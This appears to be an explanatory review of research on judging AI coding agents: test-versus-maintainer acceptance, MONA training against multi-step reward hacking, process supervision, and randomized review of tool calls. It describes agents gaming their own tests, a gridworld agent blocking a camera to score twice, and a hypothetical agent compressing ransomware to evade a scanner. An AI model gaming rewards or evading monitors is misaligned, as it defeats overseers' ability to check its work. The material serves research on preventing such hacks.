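For the second comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest review 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request, but they knew that the code had passed an automated check. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

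The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best achievable rate and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. After this adjustment, acceptance was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points lower before it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good code from a model as good code from a person, but they may have recognized some of the human solutions.

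METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged the code for about 21%, or a little under two-fifths of the code that passed. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting the rest included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to solve the original problem.

Passing the tests is still a strong predictor of whether an individual piece of code is acceptable. Maintainers reviewed 31 submissions that had failed the tests and found valid solutions that had been wrongly rejected on only 1 of 27 tasks. METR didn't choose these submissions at random, but the results suggest that code that fails the tests is rarely acceptable.

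Test results did much worse at ranking the models. The table gives each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to complete tasks that the model is expected to succeed at half the time.

| Model | Submissions that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
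| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers ranked the middle three models in the opposite order from the tests. The exact order may be due to chance, because the horizon estimates extend beyond the data and are unstable when most of the tasks are similar in length. But METR also found directly that GPT-5's code quality, which the tests don't measure, was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

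Improvements in the two measures didn't match well either. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, more code passed the tests but acceptance barely rose, because many submissions that would once have failed the tests now failed on quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, only three more submissions passed, and most of the progress was in quality.

It is unclear whether the gap between test passing and adjusted acceptance is growing. Over the whole period, adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test passing, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

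The gap also depends on the project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a correction estimated on one project could be badly wrong for another.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the comparison is more than a year old. Contamination can also make a benchmark's validation outdated, because models may have seen its tasks or solutions during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated.

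### Better tests and better uses for them

Benchmark designers can close part of the gap by adding tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes 484 wrong solutions that passed their tasks' tests. The researchers turned examples of the wrong behavior into 493 new tests, which rejected 264 of the 484. To avoid rejecting good code, they kept a test only if the known correct solutions passed it. They couldn't add any tests for 81 tasks, most often because the original human solution was the only passing solution that was correct, so they had no second one to check a new test against.

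Adding tests can also make a benchmark worse. OpenAI warns that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

An unreliable test can still be good enough for some decisions. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied 893 runs in which a coding agent chose a test, ran it and passed. The code also passed the benchmark's hidden tests 72% of the time when the agent's test came from the same file or module as those tests, and 60% of the time when the agent used other tests from the project. A developer who treated a pass on the agent's chosen test as success would often be wrong.

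Yet the first time the agent's code passed its own test was a good moment to stop the agent. With one agent program, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed their own test did so with code that failed the hidden tests, but only 2% to 6% went on to produce code that passed them. Stopping early therefore lost few successes, though it could lose more with an agent that is better at finding its own mistakes.

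Maintainers' approval is itself a surrogate for whether software works better. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for performance problems. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, 9 either made the main workload slower or did not significantly improve it. Nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs that their tests did not cover. Only one in nine of all the fixes studied included a performance test, and fixes that included tests were not detectably more likely to be merged.

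## Rewarding steps by an overseer's forecast

Automated tests are even weaker evidence of good work when the agent can influence them. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones that its later code will pass. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method for such cases called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Each action earns its immediate reward plus an *approval*, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model. Rewards from later steps don't count toward the action, so training encourages the agent to plan ahead only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

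### Hacks that take more than one step

In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high reward only through two or more steps together. For example, an agent might write an easy test and then write code that handles only the easy case. The test earns little by itself and the code would fail a good test, but together they earn full marks.

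Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to get harder as tasks get longer, because early actions can weaken later checks and the agent may reach situations nobody has seen before. They illustrate the problem with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move (move 37) that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. But if the reward might be wrong, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy that earns a lot of it is a discovery or a hack.

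### Where the foresight comes from

Let rₜ be the reward at step t and fₜ the overseer's approval. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes the first quantity below, while MONA looks for the action that maximizes the second:

ordinary: E[ rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T | hₜ, aₜ ]

MONA: E[ rₜ + fₜ | hₜ, aₜ ]

The first is the action's Q-value, assuming the agent continues with its own policy. The second replaces all later rewards with the overseer's forecast.

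Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to prove how this changes the agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary training, an action affects every later state and reward, and all those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, only rₜ and fₜ count, so the agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result, its reward and its approval. The agent can still gain by convincing the overseer that a bad action is a good one, but not by setting up a hack for later.

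A short-sighted agent can do well if the forecasts are good. Suppose fₜ is the average reward an expert would earn after taking over from the agent. Then rₜ + fₜ is the action's Q-value under the expert's policy, and the short-sighted agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, on average, from any starting point. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. In Jia and colleagues' left-or-right example, a poor policy's scores led a short-sighted agent to go right, but forecasts based on the best policy would lead it left, to the best outcome.

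### Ten copies of one test

In the main experiment, an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model rated each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The rating did not measure whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The reward for the tests counted one-tenth as much as the reward for the code.

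Both training methods used these rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted as credit for writing the tests. The figures below are invented and leave out the length penalty.

| | Ten varied tests | One easy test, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Reward for the code | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.79 | 1.10 |
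| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training strongly favors the easy test. MONA still favors it very slightly, because an easy test is easier to get right. This remaining preference is a flaw in the rating, so it is a single-step problem.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. In one problem, the agents had to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

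By about step 500, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

By the end of training, the ordinary agents scored higher on the training reward, but the MONA agents scored higher on the held-out tests, of which there were ten to twenty per problem. The paper plots these scores but doesn't state the final values in its text. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

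Two features of the setup may have affected the result. The length penalty, typically between 0.2 and 1 point, made very short code attractive, and Farquhar and colleagues think it strengthened the hack. They also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They believe the prompt subtly changed what the agents tried.

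### A box in front of the camera

A toy example allowed longer tasks of up to 50 steps. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid and can push two boxes. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route took 10 steps, it would earn about 0.9 points, while a 25-step route that blocked the camera would earn about 1.75.

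The approval came from the future reward of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures for agents that used neural networks, taken from data the original team released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Scored once, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

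To test whether MONA had worked only because the agent never came across the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. This agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

In a simpler version without neural networks, the researchers varied the *horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. MONA has a horizon of one step. Longer horizons made hacking more likely. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the one-step agent solved the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon still gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

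The safe horizon depended on how hard the hack was. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. Developers of a real agent wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

### Forecasts instead of results

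MONA's approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action. This rules out the step rewards used in Math-Shepherd and many search and web agents, because those rewards estimate an action's value from how often runs succeed after it. They are meant to reproduce the final outcome, as exact advantages do.

A step reward based on measured success does what a developer wants if the measure is sound. But if the agent can tamper with the measure, runs with tampering will appear to succeed more often, and the reward will teach the agent to tamper. Under MONA, the overseer judges each action without seeing how the run ended, so the agent learns to tamper only if the overseer approves of the tampering.

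Step judgments alone don't provide this protection. The ordinary agents in the test-writing experiment received the same ratings for their tests as the MONA agents did, but they still learned the hack because their training also credited the tests with the reward for the code.

Farquhar and colleagues expect methods of producing the approval to be less safe the more they depend on outcomes. The most cautious overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Under a looser rule, the overseer judges how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this rule to be right in many cases. An overseer could also rely on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders might foresee that a trick will earn a high reward and bid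 up its value without telling anyone that it is a trick.

Approval based on simulated results is even riskier, and approval based on the real outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. In a two-step loan application task, MONA avoided a hack that ordinary training produced. The hack returned when approval depended on how a frozen model finished the task, because the agent learned to influence that model.

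### The price of foreseeable plans

An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play move 37, because experts didn't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, lead to lower measured reward than ordinary training. They consider it most useful when the outcome measure is unreliable and people can't be confident of catching hacks. In 2025 they thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended trying closer monitoring first.

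They also describe how monitoring could fail. Suppose an agent learning to make money online starts emailing ransomware, and a program that scans outgoing code catches it. If the developers train the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval unless the overseer saw a use for it, even if the overseer had never thought of compression as a way to hide something.

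MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could write good tests and then submit code that recognizes each test's input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks like this are often easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately. Each step must also be too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

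Multi-step hacks can still occur after an incentive for them is removed. An agent might take the first step of a hack because it looks good for other reasons, and then find the second step rewarding. Looking further ahead also doesn't reliably improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

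The experimental evidence is also narrow. Both language model tasks with clear results had only two steps. In another task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't keep doing it, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent.

### The case for supervising processes

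The idea of training on approval goes back at least to a 2014 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, made a broader case in *The spectrum* (2022) for judging AI systems by how they work instead of by their results. One example in the piece is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had not watched many similar telescopes succeed.

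Another example is an AI system that advises a business. Outcome-based training teaches it to repeat decisions that turned out to be profitable, while process-based training teaches it to imitate decisions that a supervisor judged to be good before seeing the results, perhaps after a long investigation with AI tools.

Ought gives two reasons to prefer the second approach. The first is that outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody can wait decades for feedback on each forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects or each decision about AI policy. Training on outcomes therefore improves AI more at tasks with fast feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, than at tasks that need long-range judgment.

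The second reason is safety. Developers can't fully specify what they want, so they train on measures that don't completely distinguish what is good from what only seems good. Ought expects that a sufficiently capable system will raise its scores on those measures by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the work. People may be able to prevent this if they understand what each part of a system does and why that part should do it well.

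Ought's proposal restricts hidden computation more than MONA does. It would divide a task into small pieces whose purpose people can understand and limit the hidden computation in each. MONA allows any amount of hidden reasoning within a step, as long as the overseer can judge the resulting action.

Ought also admits that training on outcomes tends to work better. On any single measure, developers can almost always improve a system by training all its parts together, although the parts then lose their separate meanings. Image recognition and language processing both developed this way. DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model on final answers, which fits the pattern.

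Ought hoped that process-based systems might last because they could reject changes that made their parts harder to understand. But it conceded that this argument applies only to individual systems and is weaker than the corresponding argument for outcomes. A commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a forum version of Ought's essay, doubted even this limited argument.

### What approval leaves unsolved

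In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes (2023) examines Holden Karnofsky's version of the proposal, which is essentially MONA, and accepts that it solves one important problem. Under ordinary training, an agent with no interest in power might happen to gain some, do better as a result, and learn to seek more. Training that never rewards an action for its consequences in the world can't reinforce power-seeking in this way.

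Byrnes still expects the agent to get better at making its proposals look good. Its explanations might gradually turn into manipulation, or into false claims that the auditors can't check. Byrnes considers this much less dangerous than an agent that manipulates people into helping it escape.

The larger worry is that the agent may acquire long-term goals anyway. Predicting later events helps an agent predict what an overseer will approve, and an agent that predicts those events well may come to prefer some futures to others. If those preferences usually lead to actions the overseer likes, training will strengthen them. They might conflict with the overseer's wishes only in an unfamiliar situation, when it is too late for training to correct them. The incentive theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes what training rewards, not which goals the agent acquires.

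Byrnes also expects MONA to make very capable systems much less useful, although it might have little or no such effect on the AI of 2023. To show how strange the training is, Byrnes imagines an employee who believes that the world will end just before each email goes out, and that the boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. By contrast, even a lazy employee normally cares a little about what happens after an email arrives.

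The practical difficulty is that some actions make sense only to someone who knows everything that has happened in a project so far. If the overseer lacks that context, the agent won't learn to take those actions, and giving the overseer enough context might take as much work as repeating the project. This is a serious objection for an agent that takes hundreds of actions. The test-writing experiment provides little evidence about this problem, because an overseer can judge a test for a short Python function in isolation.

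### Replacing the perfect overseer

The approval in the gridworld came from a policy known to be good, which developers of a real agent wouldn't have. Heath replaced that policy with two small classifiers trained on sample runs. One predicted the probability of the intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

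That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might make the agent more competent, or it might bring the hack back. Heath also did only one training run for most settings. Heath checked the original result using the released data instead of a full new training run, and didn't check the language model tasks.

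The case for using MONA now depends partly on how well developers can catch reward hacking by other means. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes reward hacking as increasingly evident in 2025. In one test it reports, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 70% when the instructions asked the agent not to reward hack, and 95% when they asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Asking an agent not to hack is therefore a poor safeguard. But evaluators could detect and count these hacks, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that people can't detect.

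## Randomly reviewing an agent's tool calls

An overseer can also check an agent's actions while it works, without training the agent. For example, before an agent cancels a customer's order, a stronger model could check the proposed cancellation and correct it if needed. Reviews cost money, and a bad correction can spoil a run that was going well, so developers need to know which actions are worth reviewing. Ordinary logs can be misleading about this because staff may review mainly the calls that look risky. The depression trial's comparison of switching and augmenting had the same problem, and Frauen and colleagues describe the same bias in systems that send harder questions to a larger model.

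Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid this bias by letting chance decide which actions get a review.

### A coin toss at every call

A tool call is an agent's request to run a function, such as looking up an order or changing an address. In the main experiment, agents handled customer-service requests in the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Each time the agent proposed a call, the software froze the proposal and tossed a fair coin to decide whether to run it directly or send it to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could see the store's policy and the conversation but couldn't query the database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The run then continued, and at the end the benchmark checked whether the task had succeeded.

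The agents used two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times, for a total of 2,280 runs. Half of the tasks came from the benchmark, and the other half were variants the researchers wrote.

The design resembles a SMART but has many more decisions per run, and it comes from research on health apps. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Five times a day for six weeks, the app randomly either suggests an activity or doesn't, so it randomizes each person 210 times. Researchers can compare people with themselves at other times, so the trial needs far fewer participants than a conventional one.

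According to *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, researchers use a SMART to study how weeks or months of treatment affect a later outcome, and a micro-randomized trial to study how a brief prompt affects the next few hours. In HeartSteps, an app meant to build a lasting habit, the intermediate outcome might be the number of steps in the hour after a suggestion.

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extended the analysis to final outcomes. Among 37 HeartSteps participants, one suggestion during the first five weeks added an estimated 69 steps to the daily average in the sixth week (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). The first suggestion may have added 344 steps (−74 to 761) and later ones less, but both intervals include zero. One prompt among hundreds usually has a small effect on the end result, so measuring it takes a lot of data. Developers of AI agents have an advantage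 here because they can collect thousands of runs.

### Three ways to define the effect of a review

Suppose an agent makes two calls, one to look up an order and one to cancel it. These success rates are invented:

| Lookup reviewed | Cancellation reviewed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 65% |

The second review adds less after the first one, which has often already fixed the mistake. Sawarni and colleagues define three quantities, which have different values here:

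- *One review, with later reviews still random.* Success averages 62.5% if the lookup gets a review and 50% if it doesn't, so the effect is 12.5 points.
- *One review, with no later review.* The effect of reviewing the lookup is 60% − 40% = 20 points.
- *A rule applied throughout the run, compared with never reviewing.* A rule that reviews both calls gains 65% − 40% = 25 points.

In symbols, let Y(a; π) be the final outcome if the current call gets a review (a = 1) or runs directly (a = 0) and policy π decides on all later reviews. The effect of a review after history h is

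b(h; π) = E[ Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h ]

This is a blip with π as the continuation policy for reviews, while the agent keeps its own policy. π is the coin for the first quantity and never reviewing for the second. Sawarni and colleagues average these effects over all calls of one kind, such as all proposed cancellations.

As in a SMART, the first quantity depends on the coin's odds. If the coin landed on review 90% of the time, the effect of reviewing the lookup would be only 6.5 points. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) calls such effects "excursions" because they measure a brief departure from the trial's random policy.

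A developer also cannot generally find the value of a rule by adding up the effects of single reviews. With no later review, reviewing the lookup gains 20 points, and reviewing the cancellation gains 12.5 points when averaged over runs with and without a reviewed lookup. These effects add up to 32.5 points, but reviewing both calls gains only 25.

### Weighting by the odds of the coin

*Inverse probability weighting* estimates the effect of reviewing a call when later calls are still reviewed at random. Like Murphy's weights for a SMART, it divides each outcome by the probability of the call's assignment. If each call has a 50% chance of review, a successful run counts as +2 for a reviewed call and −2 for a call that ran directly, and a failed run counts as 0. Suppose that, for some kind of call, 70% of runs succeed after a review and 50% succeed without one. The average over all such calls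 is then ½ × 2 × 0.7 − ½ × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, the difference between the two success rates.

This estimate is noisy because every successful run moves it by a lot. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise with an outcome model, which predicts the chance of success after history h with a review, m(h, 1), and without one, m(h, 0). They start from the predicted effect and use weighting only to correct the model's errors. If A is 1 for a reviewed call and 0 otherwise, e is the probability of review and Y is the final outcome, each call gets the score

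D = m(h, 1) − m(h, 0) + (A / e) [Y − m(h, 1)] − ((1 − A) / (1 − e)) [Y − m(h, 0)]

The average of D estimates the effect. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 60% success with a review and 50% without:

| | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Call reviewed | 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.1 − 2 × 0.6 = −1.1 |
| Call run directly | 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.9 | 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.1 |

The scores average 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.30 for reviewed calls and 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.10 for the others. The overall average of 0.20 is correct even though the model predicted an effect of 0.10. The variance of the scores is about 60% lower than with weighting alone.

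A bad outcome model therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the model predicts outcomes only for runs it wasn't trained on. Sawarni and colleagues divide the runs into five groups and predict outcomes for each group with a model trained on the other four. They also add up the scores within each run before calculating the margin of error, because all calls in a run share one outcome.

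### Taking out the later reviews

Weighting works badly for the other two quantities. In a run with ten calls, the chance that the coin orders no review after the first call is 1 in 512, so only four or five of 2,280 such runs would show what happens without later reviews. Sawarni and colleagues instead use *g-estimation*, a close relative of A-learning, which subtracts the effects of later reviews from the outcome. In the two-call example it works like this:

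1. Start with the last call. Reviewing the cancellation adds 5 points if the lookup was reviewed and 20 points if it wasn't.
2. Subtract that effect from the outcome of every run in which the cancellation was reviewed. A successful run with both reviews goes from 1 to 0.95, and one with only the second review goes from 1 to 0.80.
3. Compare lookups using the corrected outcomes. These now average 60% with a review of the lookup and 40% without, so the effect is 20 points.

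To value a rule, the analyst adds the effect of a review wherever the rule requires one that the coin didn't order, and subtracts it in the opposite case:

V(π) = E[ Y + Σₜ (π(hₜ) − Aₜ) b(hₜ; π) ]

Average success in the experiment is 56.25%. Reviewing the cancellations that went unreviewed because of the coin flip would add 6.25 points. Reviewing the skipped lookups as well would add another 2.5, because the cancellation that follows would now always be reviewed. The total is 65%, as in the table.

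A real agent's history almost never repeats, so nobody can measure the effect separately after every history. Sawarni and colleagues assume that the effect is a weighted sum of features they chose by hand. The retail version has 24 features, including which tool the agent wants to use, whether an earlier call returned an error and whether the customer has confirmed. The weights can differ between four phases of the task. For example, they can change once the agent has identified the customer.

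If that assumption is wrong, the answer can be wrong too, as when an analyst assumed that augmenting helps equally after either first treatment. Here, leaving whether the lookup had been reviewed out of the model would change its estimated effect from 20 points to 12.5. Qian warns that models of this kind need strong assumptions when a trial has hundreds of decisions. Estimating a review's effect doesn't require a model of that effect if later reviews are still random, but it does if there are no later reviews. Estimates for whole rules also require a model.

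### Nine rules checked by running them

When later calls were still reviewed at random, reviewing a call helped the GPT-5 nano agent, whether the call looked something up or changed the store's records. The intervals were above zero for order cancellations and item changes, but not for payment changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all lookups was close to zero, but reviewing requests for a customer's account details clearly helped. A developer who saw only the average might have stopped reviewing lookups.

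Sawarni and colleagues then tested the method that depends on modeling assumptions. They wrote nine rules, each of which reviews one kind of call throughout a run and lets all other calls run without review. They used the method to estimate each rule's gain from the 2,280 randomized GPT-5 nano runs, and measured the gain directly by applying the rule in 456 new runs. Both estimates were positive for all nine rules. The direct estimate fell inside the method's 95% interval for eight rules, and the two intervals overlapped for all nine.

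This is encouraging, and better evidence than most methods for judging steps have, but the test is still fairly loose. If about half of the runs succeed and the comparison without reviews also uses 456 runs, the direct estimate has a margin of error of roughly 6.5 points, which is too large to detect an error of a few points in the model. The nine results also aren't independent if all the rules are compared with the same runs without reviews, because bad luck in those runs would make every rule look good.

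Randomizing the reviews still saves runs. Testing nine rules directly took 4,104 runs, not counting those for the comparison. The randomized runs can be reused to evaluate a tenth rule, provided the features describe that rule well enough.

### Forty-nine groups of phone tools

The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, has agents complete tasks on a simulated phone with 33 tools. Each agent made 3,096 runs. The outcome is the benchmark's partial-credit score.

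For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls to the time and calculation tools raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6) for calls that build a timestamp from a date and time. Those calls look like good ones to review when only some can be reviewed.

But Sawarni and colleagues report results for 49 overlapping groups of calls. If review had no effect in any group, two or three of the 49 intervals would still exclude zero by chance, on average. A standard correction for 49 comparisons would widen the timestamp interval to about −3 to 16. Sawarni and colleagues don't make this correction, and recommend treating such results as candidates for a new trial planned in advance. They also chose part of the ToolSandbox model after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals don't account for that choice.

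In a third benchmark, they used the same design to measure how misleading feedback affects a coding agent's tendency to break rules. They found that the effect depends on the state of the task.

### Small agents and short runs

Both customer-service agents were small models that did little reasoning, and the reviewer was a newer model told to reason hard. The benefit of review may shrink as agents improve, or stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder for a reviewer to catch. Sawarni and colleagues call for tests on frontier agents. Their results also measure success without subtracting the cost of the reviews, which a developer would have to take into account.

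The tasks are much shorter than the hours-long projects that motivate step judgments. The outcome model in the retail experiment could include up to 28 earlier decisions with GPT-5 nano and 14 with Claude Haiku 5.5. In a run with 300 calls, one review would probably change the outcome less. G-estimation would also have to subtract the effects of many more later reviews, so errors in the assumed model could add up more.

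The intervals also treat the ten runs of each task as independent, so they may be too narrow for predicting what review would do on new tasks. The method can randomize review only at points that software can recognize, such as a tool call. Sawarni and colleagues would like to randomize at moments defined by meaning, such as when an agent contradicts itself, but a model would first have to detect those moments reliably.

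### Checking a step judgment against measured effects

Data like these could also validate a step judgment. Sawarni and colleagues don't try this, so what follows is an inference from their design.

Their method can estimate the effect of review for any group of calls defined by information available before the coin toss. A score given to the proposed call is such information. A developer could have a judge score every call before the toss, sort the calls by score and estimate the effect of review in each third. With invented results for two judges:

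| Judge's score | Effect of review, judge 1 | Effect of review, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +12 points | +4 points |
| Middle third | +3 points | +5 points |
| Highest third | −1 point | +5 points |

Low scores from judge 1, but not from judge 2, show where a review will help. Judge 2 might still be good at predicting which runs will fail, perhaps because it detects which tasks are hard.

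A flat result like judge 2's could also occur because the reviewer can't fix the bad calls. The effect of review is the Q-value of the reviewer's action minus that of the original call, so a bad call shows no effect if the reviewer can't improve on it. To test the judge more directly, the developer could ask the reviewer for an alternative to every call before the coin toss, and use the toss only to choose which of the two to carry out. The measured effect is then the difference in Q-value between two known actions, and the developer can check whether the judge tends to score the better action higher. This would test whether the judge ranks actions correctly for the current agent, but not whether the ranking would stay correct after training.

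Such a test needs about 5,800 calls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in effect between two groups, if scores vary as much as in the weighting example. It needs more if many of the calls come from the same runs. Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 365 calls per group.

A judge can also correctly detect an error but choose the wrong response. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave household agents in ALFWorld outdated or missing observations, then continued each run twice from the same state, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. The fresh look rescued some failing runs but ruined others that would have succeeded. Because a high chance of error doesn't imply that looking again will help, they trained a program to predict success with and without the fresh look. Using this program raised the success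 rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, a net gain of nine successes in 300 test runs.

Sawarni and colleagues' data don't show how many runs review rescues and how many it harms. A gain of 10 points could mean that review rescues 10 runs in 100 and harms none, or that it rescues 40 and harms 30. We can't tell which, because we see each run with only one set of coin tosses.

### Replaying one failed run

Random review measures the average effect for a kind of call, but after a serious failure, a developer usually wants to know which step of that run caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that when models were asked to identify the step by reading the log, the best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14%. Shah instead returns to a step, lets the same agent choose again, continues the run from there many times and measures how often the failure recurs.

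Rerunning an agent from one step also redoes every later step, so an early step can be blamed for a later mistake. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 3 half the time, and no other step matters. If a run has failed, rerunning it from step 1 or step 3 succeeds half the time, because both redo step 3. Rerunning it from step 4 never succeeds, because the mistake has already been made. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which rerunning still makes a clear difference.

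Some runs fail only when two steps both go wrong. If each step goes wrong 30% of the time, redrawing one while keeping the other's mistake prevents 70% of failures. The figures for the two steps add up to 140%, but redrawing both prevents only 91% of failures. Shah splits the credit with the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be redrawn. Each step contributes 70 percentage points if redrawn first and 21 if redrawn second, an average of 45.5. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 in a simulation of this case. The method has been validated only on such simulations, and its demonstrations use imitation tools because a real refund can't be replayed.

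In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose three replacements for a step, and they blame the step for the failure if any replacement makes the run succeed. They report repairing 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs. But on three of their four benchmarks, a model predicted the result of the replacement instead of running it. On the fourth, where they ran the repaired code, the method fixed 41% of failures. A simpler method that asks the model to revise its whole answer fixed 80%, though it made larger edits. The rule also blames steps too readily. If each replacement has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of the three will succeed about half the time.

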